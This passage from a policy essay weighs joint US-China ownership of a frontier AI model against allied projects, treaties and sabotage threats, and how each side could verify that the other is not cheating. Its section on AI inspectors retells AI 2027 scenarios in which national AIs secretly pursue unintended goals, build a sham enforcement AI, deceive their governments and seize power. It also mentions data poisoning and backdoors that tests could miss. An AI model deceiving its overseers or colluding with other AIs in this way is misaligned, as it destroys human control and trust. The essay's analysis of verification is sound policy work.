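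The owners could also train a model by pooling their data inside trusted hardware, which can keep the data private and reveal only the finished model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, recommends this over *federated learning*, in which each participant trains on its own private data and sends only updates to a central site. Federated learning requires a lot of communication and produces less accurate models. But if American engineers can't read the Chinese training data, they also can't check it for the few hundred documents that might plant a hidden behaviour.

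*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and a second processor that enforces rules about what the chip may do. The chip's owner or a quorum of states could set these rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second processor could reject any update that the agreed parties hadn't approved, and permanently disable the chip if someone tried to open the enclosure. The chips could then block fine-tuning of the joint model unless both countries consented.

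This hardware is still a proposal, and its designers warn that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules. The makers of existing trusted execution environments designed them mainly to keep out hackers and dishonest system administrators, but the host of a joint model would be a government with laboratories and months of physical access. In October 2025, American researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's secure processors with equipment costing under $1,000, connected between a server's processor and its memory. With a stolen signing key, a host could convince the other holders that an ordinary computer was a sealed one, and they would send it their parts of the key.

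China would also have to trust the manufacturer. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. Publishing the design would help, but the delivered chips might not match it, so the two countries could take apart a random sample. If one chip in a thousand had been altered, a sample of 5,000 would have a better than 99% chance of including an altered chip, though inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) treats this kind of international trust as a separate requirement from making the technology work.

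The owners might avoid relying on sealed chips by never putting the weights in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way for several participants to train and run a model in pieces, each holding only some of its layers. To stop anyone from collecting the pieces one by one, the system keeps changing how they fit together. For example, the American piece might double every number it sends this week while the Chinese piece halves what it receives, so the answers stay the same. If they multiply and divide by three next week, an American piece copied this week won't fit a Chinese piece copied then. The real system uses more complicated transformations, and the paper estimates that reassembling a model from mismatched pieces would cost about as much as training it from scratch.

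Two states could each keep half of the model's layers. Either could then stop the model by disconnecting its half, which would physically enforce the rule that one owner can shut it down. The model would also be slow, because each fragment of text would require a signal to travel between the halves and back. If they were 10,000 kilometres apart, that round trip would take at least a tenth of a second in optical fibre. One conversation could therefore produce no more than ten fragments a second, although the system could handle many conversations at once. And because each state would legitimately hold half of the model and could query the whole, it might be able to train a replacement for the missing half more cheaply than the paper's estimate suggests.

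None of these methods would stop engineers from taking the lab's know-how home.

### When the host shuts a partner out

A partner that depends on another country's data centres can lose access to the model even if nobody steals it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using that model and the less restricted Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone.

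The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards: asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same, and that defenders use this ability every day. Before the order, American controls had covered chips and chipmaking tools rather than access to the models themselves, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

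Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the episode had raised the question of technological sovereignty, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

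The interruption was short, and American customers lost access too. But if a joint lab had all its chips in Nevada, an order like this would lock half its engineers out of their own model within hours. China could try to exempt them by treaty. A co-owner would have a stronger legal claim than Anthropic's British customers, who had only a commercial contract, but it would have to press that claim while the host was still running the model.

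### Eurodif

Iran's investment in Eurodif shows what a share in another country's plant is worth. Eurodif, founded in 1973, enriched uranium in France for several countries that helped to finance it. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the Shah of Iran lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 for the right to buy a tenth of the output, and paid another $180 million in 1977. FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* describes a document showing that Iran also owned about 10% of Eurodif indirectly, through its 40% share of a company that owned 25%.

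The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Iran's new government cancelled the contract because Ayatollah Khomeini was not interested in nuclear power at first. It demanded its money back. French companies wanted compensation and tried to seize the repayments France owed, which led to the French court case reported in *Société Eurodif and Others* (2021). The two sides settled only at the end of 1991. Iran got $1.6 billion for its 1974 loan, a return of roughly 3% a year, well below inflation.

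By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France said that the contract had expired in 1990, and refused to deliver while Iran was under Western sanctions. Iran still owned its share but never received any fuel.

So France didn't simply expel a loyal partner, as Iranian officials sometimes suggest, but Iran had no way to force its return when it wanted to come back. The plant was in France and governed only by French law, and the foreign shareholders had no access to the technology. Urenco's partners had an international agreement and a more equal position. A refund would be even less useful to an excluded owner of an AI model, because the rival could train several new models in the years before the refund arrived.

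Iranian officials still cite Eurodif to justify enriching uranium at home. The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* suggests they also want to keep the option of building a bomb, so the grievance may be partly an excuse. Either way, a partner that expects to be excluded has a good reason to start a secret national project first.

### Shares in place of a treaty

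In 2025 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *open global investment*, under which companies developing AGI would sell shares around the world, including to rival governments, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. He argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments could invent in a hurry, and that rich and powerful shareholders everywhere would defend it. Several AI companies already have foreign investors, so the proposal wouldn't require very much change.

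A country could own many shares but have little say in how the company is run. Bostrom would allow different classes of share, with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, and some classes could be open only to countries that accept rules on responsible AI. If a company had 10,000 ordinary shares with one vote each and 40 special shares with 1,000 votes each, a country with 20% of the ordinary shares would have 4% of the votes (2,000 of 50,000).

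The American government would promise not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell, but it could still regulate what the company develops and whom it supplies. Chinese shareholders would therefore be as powerless as anyone else against an order like that of June 2026, though they would still own part of the profits. To discourage Washington from breaking its promise, the company could put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if it did.

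Bostrom accepts that a rival such as China would keep its own AI projects even if it had invested heavily. He claims only that a financial stake might make those projects less urgent. This is plausible, and a stake requires much less trust than a joint lab. But it offers money to a country whose main fear is military, and Eurodif suggests that investors can eventually recover their money without getting the product.

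### What each partner keeps

Two governments that distrust each other will want to know before they sign what they would have left if the venture ended.

| Arrangement | What the United States could still run | What China could still run |
|---|---|---|
| Each country has a copy and its own chips | The latest joint model | The latest joint model |
| All weights and chips are in Nevada | The latest joint model | Nothing |
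| Both countries have chips, and the key is divided | Its chips, but not the joint model | Its chips, but not the joint model |

If each country holds a copy of the weights, a partner that leaves loses only its share of future models. It would be most tempted to leave just after the lab finished a very good model, or when its own secret model was ready. Under the Nevada arrangement, only China would lose much by leaving, so Beijing would have few reasons to accept it.

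If the key to the weights is divided between the partners, ending the partnership would hurt both equally, which should discourage either from leaving. But neither could then safely let its tax office or power grid depend on the joint model. Each would want a national model in reserve, and the better that model became, the less the threat of losing the joint one would deter its owner from leaving.

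The partners could agree that if the venture ends, the holders of the weights will release a copy to both of them. Hospitals and power companies could then keep using the model, but a partner that wanted a private copy could get one by leaving. Releasing only a version at least two years old would make leaving less tempting. An old model could still schedule operations and check pump code, but it would be of little use in a race. But the departing partner's engineers would know how the lab had trained the newest model.

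## Checking that neither partner builds its own model in secret

A partner could also use that knowledge without leaving. Its engineers would keep working at the joint lab and its delegates would keep voting on the council, while a second team at home secretly trained a better model. That would defeat the purpose of joint ownership, which depends on the joint model being the best.

Voting rules and divided keys apply only to the joint model, so they can't stop a partner from building its own in secret. Each government would have to believe it could detect the other's secret project before that project overtook the joint lab. A government that doubted this would want a secret project of its own as insurance, and its partner could reason the same way. The joint lab might then continue for show while the two governments competed through their secret projects.

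Joint ownership would also make cheating easier. A partner could use the lab's know-how in its hidden project, and if it held a copy of the weights, it could secretly improve the joint model instead of training one from scratch.

### What a hidden project needs

A hidden project needs chips, and chips need electricity. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, more than the same number of American homes use. A large training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for months. It also probably takes a few hundred good researchers, whose colleagues may notice that they are gone. The project might also depend on an algorithmic advance, meaning a better way of training. This is the hardest thing to detect, because it can fit on a few pages and doesn't give off heat as chips do.

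A partner could build its own model in an undeclared data centre, which inspectors would have to find. It could also build one in a declared data centre and lie about what the chips are doing, so inspectors would have to check the chips' work too.

Both partners would also need to agree on what counts as cheating, since each would have plenty of chips at home for running the joint model and could use them to train another. The most likely rule is a limit on the size of any training run outside the lab. Developers measure size in FLOP, the total number of additions and multiplications. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a rule for a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². GPT-4, which OpenAI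 released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the proposed maximum, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI.

Scher and colleagues want to halt development of the most advanced AI, whereas joint owners would continue it. The owners could set higher limits, but they would need much the same checks.

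### Counting chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to monitor, because frontier models need it. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record how many leave each factory and check that the same number arrive at registered data centres. A large shortfall would suggest a hidden project.

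Scher and colleagues propose forbidding anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in total, outside monitored sites. A small company could still experiment, since 16 H100s running at typical speeds would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, though reaching 10²⁴ would take about five years.

This method would be good at catching large diversions of new chips, but it would miss many chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the median estimate. This uncertainty is large enough that a project with half a million chips could go undetected.

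Paper records aren't enough either. The Cipher Brief reports that in October 2025 a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme that used falsified shipping records to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, that is about 5,000 chips. Inspectors would therefore have to check the actual chips, and also count those China makes at home. An amnesty might help, since owners of smuggled chips would have little reason to register them if they expected to lose them.

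The most detailed plan for such a system comes from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. Its *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. They would track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The untracked 1.5% would have been about 330,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures for the world's stock. In 100 days, that many chips could do more than fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4.

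But a hidden project has to overtake the joint lab, not GPT-4. In one branch of Plan A, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents when the world has 200 million, half of them used for AI research. With one two-hundredth of the research computing power, it progresses slowly. Such a project would be little threat to a joint lab that kept advancing, but it would have time to catch up if the lab stopped for several years to work on safety. *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

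Counting new chips could start fairly soon. Finding the old ones would take much longer, and every year of delay adds to their number.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors who visit a declared data centre can count the chips and check what they are being used for. The crudest way to prevent large-scale training there is to remove the high-speed cables between servers. Small groups of chips can still run a trained model, but thousands of them can't train one together. This needs no new technology, though it would also prevent a lot of legitimate work.

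A more selective method uses *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic among the chips or between the chips and their users. The data centre's operator would record the work done there, and the inspectors would repeat a random sample of it on a computer they trust. If 1% of the recorded work were false, a sample of 500 items would have a more than 99% chance of including a false one.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that taps work only if they intercept nearly all the traffic. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work. An operator might lay a hidden cable or send signals through changes in the power supply, but only if it thought it could escape detection, because being caught once could end the agreement. An attacker in ordinary computer security needs to find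 only one gap, but this operator would have to avoid every detector every day. If a hidden signal had a 1% chance of discovery per day, a project that relied on it for 300 days would have a 95% chance of being found out.

Some training is also hard to tell from ordinary use. When developers train a model by rewarding correct answers, the chips spend much of their time producing answers, just as they would for customers. Inspectors would need to check whether developers then used the answers for training. They also couldn't find undeclared sites by visiting declared ones.

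*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips until better devices exist.

### Chips that report on themselves

Devices inside or attached to the chips could replace some of these visits. For example, an inspector's computer could send a chip a random number, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. This would show that a chip registered in Nevada had gone to Shanghai, but not which building it was in. Other devices could report when a chip joined an unusually large training run.

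The main weakness is the secret key. Researchers have extracted keys from some secure processors, and anyone who extracted this one could make another computer answer in the chip's place. The devices also would not help monitor chips that lack them, including most of those already in use. Simple location checks could come fairly soon, but hardware that can withstand an attack by a government laboratory is further off. Even then, China would have to trust American devices, or the two countries would have to build them together.

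### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies can look for a project without its owner's permission. Satellites can spot new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and spies can follow purchases and intercept messages. Both countries already do this, so it is the most readily available method. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an American government AI project have a special division to track its rivals' progress.

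Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but some sites would hide them better. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Plan A includes a war game about a secret Chinese data centre under a hydroelectric dam and explains why the project would probably fail. A dam has its own electricity and plenty of cooling water. Half a million H100s would need about 700 megawatts, and that draw might be hard to notice from outside because it is only roughly 3% of the Three Gorges Dam's capacity.

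Sometimes a better clue is that researchers stop publishing or leave their jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin. The partners in a joint lab would know one another's best researchers personally, so they might notice quickly if twenty of them took unexplained jobs elsewhere. However, many AI companies already keep their research secret for commercial reasons, so a halt in publishing reveals less than it did in 1942.

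Intelligence is also hard to use as proof. If an American spy reported a hidden laboratory, Washington might be unable to show its evidence to Beijing or the council's neutral members without exposing the spy.

### Whistleblowers

People inside a project can reveal things satellites can't detect, such as an algorithmic advance. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so inspectors could interview many of them. Suppose each member of a hidden project has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one member reports it that year is then 39% for a project with 500 members and 86% for one with 2,000. These figures assume that people decide independently, but in practice they might all be loyal or all be afraid.

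The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that secretly developed them. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. Western governments became suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military plant in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but they learned the programme's true scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A whistleblower revealed what other methods had missed, but only after more than fifteen years, and a hidden AI project might need only two years to build its model.

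Legal protection would encourage people to come forward sooner. For an American project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting staff who reasonably believe a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely, in place of the current requirement of a "substantial and specific danger". But her proposal is for engineers who warn their own government about safety. An engineer who told Beijing about a secret American model would probably go to prison for espionage. Both countries would have to make it legal to report cheating to the joint council, and a Chinese engineer would have to trust his government to honor that protection.

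As AI systems take over more of the research, a hidden project will also need fewer people, and whistleblowing will become less reliable.

### When training gets cheaper

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, is fairly optimistic about checking compliance with AI agreements. He thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states have managed in nuclear arms control. His conclusion applies mainly to AI that relies on thousands of highly specialised chips, and better training methods could undermine it.

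Suppose improvements reduce the computing power needed to train a model by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years, 1,200 in four and fewer than 140 in six. That many chips would use about as much electricity as a supermarket. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of the world's chips, the missing 1% would be enough to train thousands of such models.

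The joint lab would benefit from the same improvements and, with far more chips, could train much better models. A drop in the compute needed for training therefore doesn't automatically help a hidden project overtake the lab. The danger is greater if the hidden project makes a discovery the lab doesn't know about, or if a model of a certain ability is dangerous no matter how much better the lab's model is.

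In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant warned that if the two governments watched each other's researchers but kept the results from everyone else, both would learn of any extremely efficient method, and each could then run it in secret. A joint lab would create this situation by design. Plan A addresses this by publishing research and deliberately slowing the improvement of algorithms, so that most progress comes from chips, which are easier to count. Another participant argued that publishing would only speed up dangerous discoveries, and wanted legal penalties for spreading them. A third thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, a small hidden project would find few extremely efficient methods by itself, though it could still use those its engineers brought home from the joint lab.

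Ordinary computers could eventually be used for secret training too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* relays Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. No government could secretly use that many today, but one might be able to if production of consumer devices grew enormously. Plan A assumes that computing power nobody can track won't become a practical threat for about ten years.

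### How reliable detection has to be

The payoffs from the earlier arms race example can show how valuable good inspection is. Each partner gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both build. If only one builds, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. But if the honest partner catches the cheat in time to respond, which happens with probability *d*, both get 2 instead.

A lone cheat then gets 5 with probability 1 − *d* and 2 with probability *d*, or 5 − 3*d* on average. Its victim gets 2*d*. If a partner believes with probability *p* that the other is holding back, its two choices are worth:

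- Holding back: 4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*)
- Building: (5 − 3*d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*)

Holding back is at least as good as building when

*p* ≥ 2(1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*)

The table shows the result for several values of *d*, and how it changes if a lone cheat who escapes detection gets 10 instead of 5, or if a cheat who is caught gets 0 instead of 2.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Trust needed | If undetected cheating pays 10 | If a caught cheat gets 0 |
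|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% | No amount is enough | 67% |
| 1/2 | 67% | No amount is enough | 40% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 50% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 14% | 5% |

If inspectors catch fewer than a third of cheats, a partner does better by secretly building its own model, even if it is certain the other is honest. Above that level, better detection quickly makes up for a lack of trust. But if a secret lead is worth 10, inspectors have to catch at least three-quarters of cheats. Inspection therefore has to work best when a lead in AI could be decisive, which is also when joint ownership is most attractive. The threat of punishment also helps. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, each country's newest computers would be within the other's reach if the deal collapsed, so a cheat could lose the advantage it hoped to gain.

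The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of *d*. The formula treats detection as a single event, but a secret project might face a 30% chance of discovery each year. Its chance of discovery would then be 51% over two years and 66% over three, so anything that speeds up training lowers the chance of being caught. The formula also leaves out false alarms. If two honest partners had a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that one was cheating, and both then started building, the trust needed at *d* = 1/2 would rise from 67% to 77%.

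Leaders must also act on what the inspectors find. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* includes the objection that leaders can explain away evidence of cheating. In 1983 American satellites discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty limiting missile defences prohibited it. Soviet officials claimed that it was for tracking spacecraft and didn't admit the violation until 1989. The delay did little harm because a radar takes years to build, but a six-year argument about whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers would end long after the answer mattered.

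### What inspectors would learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that the main obstacle to arms control is inspection. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure a state is keeping the agreement, but what they see may help an enemy attack it. Suppose American officials needed access to 60% of Chinese data centres to be sure China was complying, while Chinese generals thought access to more than 40% would let the Americans learn how to cripple their forces. No level of inspection would satisfy both, even if neither side wanted to cheat.

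One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had to admit United Nations weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors investigated Saddam Hussein's security services because the services helped to hide the weapons programmes. American intelligence obtained some of what the inspectors learned, and in December 1998 American aircraft bombed several of the services' buildings. Coe and Vaynman also examine the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. The three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off has mattered in some of the largest rivalries, though that doesn't prove it explains the rest.

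An inspector who could read everything in a data centre would find a hidden training run, but would also see the civilian and military secrets that make a ban on military use so hard to check. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (Friedman) argues of Plan A that shared fear of AI doesn't settle who inspects sites linked to the military or who keeps the lead. Equal access to a joint model would partly settle who keeps the lead, but not who inspects those sites.

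The most promising answer is to give inspectors less information. Network taps could encrypt their recordings, and a sealed computer could repeat a sample of the work and report only whether the results matched. The two countries could also set aside a fixed number of chips for military use, which inspectors would count but not examine. If the number were small enough, no one could train a rival to the joint model on them. But both militaries would probably ask for a large number, and the exempt sites would be the obvious place to hide extra chips.

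Nuclear engineers have tried something like the sealed computer. Between 1996 and 2002, American and Russian experts worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency on a detector that could examine material from a warhead and show only a green or red light. The host had to be sure the detector recorded no secrets, and the inspectors had to be sure the host hadn't rigged the light. The three parties never put the detector into use.

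Another approach is to let inspectors in but allow the host to cover sensitive equipment. The Chemical Weapons Convention takes this approach, letting any member demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory. As of the mid-2020s, no member had made such a demand. The right to do so may still deter some cheating, but there is little experience to support plans that rely on surprise inspections of data centres.

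In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) thinks that there are workable ways to verify some agreements, and that research now could reduce the costs and security concerns. He is more pessimistic about verifying detailed rules for mobile AI devices in weapons. A hidden frontier project should be easier to check for than software in a drone because it needs a large fixed site. Some of the research could begin without an agreement on joint ownership. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. It also cites a July 2026 appeal in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

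### An AI that inspects for both sides

An AI inspector seems to avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. It could examine every record in a data centre, report only whether it had found a violation, and then be erased along with everything it had learned. A more powerful inspector could also enforce the agreement.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create an institution run by AGI and let it defend itself, it could pursue the goals they gave it for millions of years. Human institutions drift because officials die, change their minds or reinterpret old rules. An AI's goals are stored as data, so its keepers could store exact copies in many places and compare them to correct errors. The argument is that this would be technically feasible if people could reliably give an AI the goals they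 intended. If they got the goals wrong, the mistake could also last for millions of years.

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the United States and China try such an arrangement in 2029. After a frightening arms build-up, they agree to replace their national AIs with Consensus-1, a new AI that is supposed to have the goal of helping both countries flourish. The two national AIs design it and its hardware together, and each country installs it on its own chips while the other watches.

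A note beside the story explains how this could deal with hidden national projects. If one country broke the agreement when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight the 30% of its own computers that already ran the new AI, as well as all of its rival's computers. Once the replacement was nearly finished, the new AI on a country's own computers would search for any data centre that country had hidden. In the formula, *d* would then be close to 1, and neither side would need much goodwill.

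But in the story the agreement is a sham. The two national AIs have secretly developed goals their makers never intended. They design Consensus-1 to serve a compromise between those goals, and it later takes over the world.

A later scenario, written with help from the AI Futures Project, has more competing AIs and a less catastrophic ending. An American AI that is loyal to its makers negotiates with two disloyal ones, one of which already has great influence over the Chinese government. The three design a Consensus-1 to enforce an arms control treaty between the human governments, and they build in a secret agreement that gives the disloyal AIs three-quarters of outer space. A few American leaders know about this agreement, but the Chinese leaders don't. Factories need most of a year to make enough special chips to run Consensus-1, and for the first few months the countries have to enforce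 the treaty by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Consensus-1 then works as designed, but the Chinese leaders lose power and discover too late that their own AI had betrayed them.

These stories show that an AI could successfully enforce a bargain that isn't the one both governments thought they had made. Because they are stories, they can't show how likely any of this is.

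Before China let such an AI into its data centres, it would need to be confident that the AI would report American cheating as readily as Chinese cheating. Its engineers couldn't confirm this by reading the weights. They could test the AI, but the tests would probably miss a hidden behaviour that made it ignore one particular site. They could ask another AI to examine it, but an examiner clever enough to understand it would need checking too. A less capable examiner might not understand it. In *AI 2027*, the older AI that supervises a newer one can't understand the newer one's internal language.

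The two countries would need to trust an AI inspector before it could make up for their lack of trust in each other. Building it together wouldn't solve this problem, because each side would still wonder what the other's engineers had put into it. The gradual replacement in *AI 2027* doesn't solve it either. It makes backing out dangerous, but that helps only if the new AI is what both sides believe it to be.

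The partners could avoid part of the problem by using AI only to choose sites for human inspectors to visit. Each country could use its own model to search satellite pictures, shipping records and power data for suspicious sites. Inspectors who find an empty warehouse can tell that the model was wrong, whoever trained it. Neither country would have to trust the other's model, but both would have to hand over honest records and let inspectors in, and a site that both models missed would stay hidden.

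## Arrangements that ask for less trust

Policing a joint lab would require counting chips, inspecting data centres, and relying on spies and whistleblowers, and it could still fail. Several writers prefer alternatives to a model shared by the United States and China. The United States could build one with its allies, without China. The two rivals could agree to stop AI development at a certain level, or each could threaten to sabotage the other's project if it went too far. Developers could also publish their models' weights, which would give both countries the same models without a common owner.

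The table compares these arrangements with joint ownership from the point of view of one of the two rivals.

| Arrangement | What it must reveal | What it gives up | If the other side cheats | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint ownership | Its know-how and most of its computing sites | Sole control of its best model | It has helped to train a rival's engineers | Equal use of the newest joint model |
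| A project without the rival | Only the test results it chooses to share | Nothing | There is no agreement to break, and the race goes on | Its lead and its allies' help |
| Mutual limits | Its chips, data centres and researchers | More advanced models | It can impose sanctions or attack the secret project | The models it already has |
| Threats of sabotage | Whatever spies find out | Data centres that nobody can attack | It sabotages the rival's project | Its own models, short of superintelligence |
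| Published weights | The weights, to everyone | Control over who uses them | It still has everything the rival has published | Free use of the rival's published models |

### A project that leaves the rival out

Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University describes four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National regulators would make developers assess the risks of very large training runs before starting them. An international agency would check the regulators' work, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. The United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. Belfield calls a US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable", because frontier AI has so many military uses and a partner could steal it.

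He compares the allied project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which countries that pay more get more of the technology and get it earlier. All the data centres would be in the United States, under American guard, and Washington would consult its allies but probably make the decisions itself. Allies can accept such terms more easily than rivals, but even allies can lose their share. In 2019 Washington removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, even though Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it.

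Belfield thinks China would find an allied project less alarming than a purely American one. A president would have trouble persuading several allies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also have to tell one another when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this information with Beijing. He ranks the allied project above private and national ones on peacefulness and four other criteria, but last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement and don't include a US-China project.

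He concedes that China might still feel threatened, since the plan would keep it from getting the best chips. In his view, a state that can't win the race can submit, negotiate or threaten. An allied project would make negotiation easier by producing information to share, but it would not offer China any part of the model.

Abecassis and colleagues would leave out both the United States and China. They want a group of "bridge powers" to build a model together. These are mid-sized economies with good researchers but too little computing power to reach the frontier alone. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and a group could afford that more easily than a single country. They also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than those two. But that count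 includes people who left for California years ago and would have to be persuaded to return.

Chips are the bigger problem. The European Union plans five sites with at least 100,000 AI chips each. If each chip were equal to an H100, the total would be about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Most would also be American, so the US government could block their sale. Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek came close to the frontier by using better methods on a smaller budget.

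Such a project could protect its members from being cut off, as foreign users of Anthropic's models were in June 2026. It wouldn't give Washington or Beijing any reason to stop racing, but it could make a later joint lab more workable. Neutral countries with their own engineers and a fairly good model would be better able to judge disputes between the two main owners.

### Limits without a shared model

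Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, both countries would keep using the AI they already had, and neither would get access to the other's models. Large new training runs and research into better training methods would stop, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues object to any continued development, including by a joint lab, because nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. But they suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project might be one of the conditions for lifting the limits, so a treaty could come before joint ownership instead of replacing it.

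The treaty would let a country request an inspection of any suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But an executive council would first have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so each could apparently block inspections of its own territory.

The treaty therefore relies heavily on force. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could impose sanctions, sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. It is hard to imagine the United States or China, both nuclear powers, keeping that promise after an air strike on its own soil. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters,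 but nobody could make either country do this without risking war.

A freeze would also affect the two countries unequally. Scher and colleagues estimate that the best Chinese company is only about six months behind, so China would not be stuck with much worse models. But it would have about a seventh of America's computing power to run them on, and it could not compensate by developing a better model. The United States would have to give up the chance to extend its lead. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A hunter in the stag hunt who doubts the other hunters reasons the same way, and a treaty with good inspection is meant to address that doubt.

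### Threatening to sabotage the rival

Deterrence does not require a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that each power should be ready to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that rivals have good reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, because that state will either control it, which endangers them, or lose control of it, which endangers everyone. A state that expects its rivals to intervene may never start the project.

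This arrangement requires very little trust, but its conditions are odd. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep the models away from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for a rival government to see what was going on and interfere. Each government would have to leave its most valuable project open to attack. Both would also need to know which activities would provoke an attack, and believe that the other was able and willing to carry one out.

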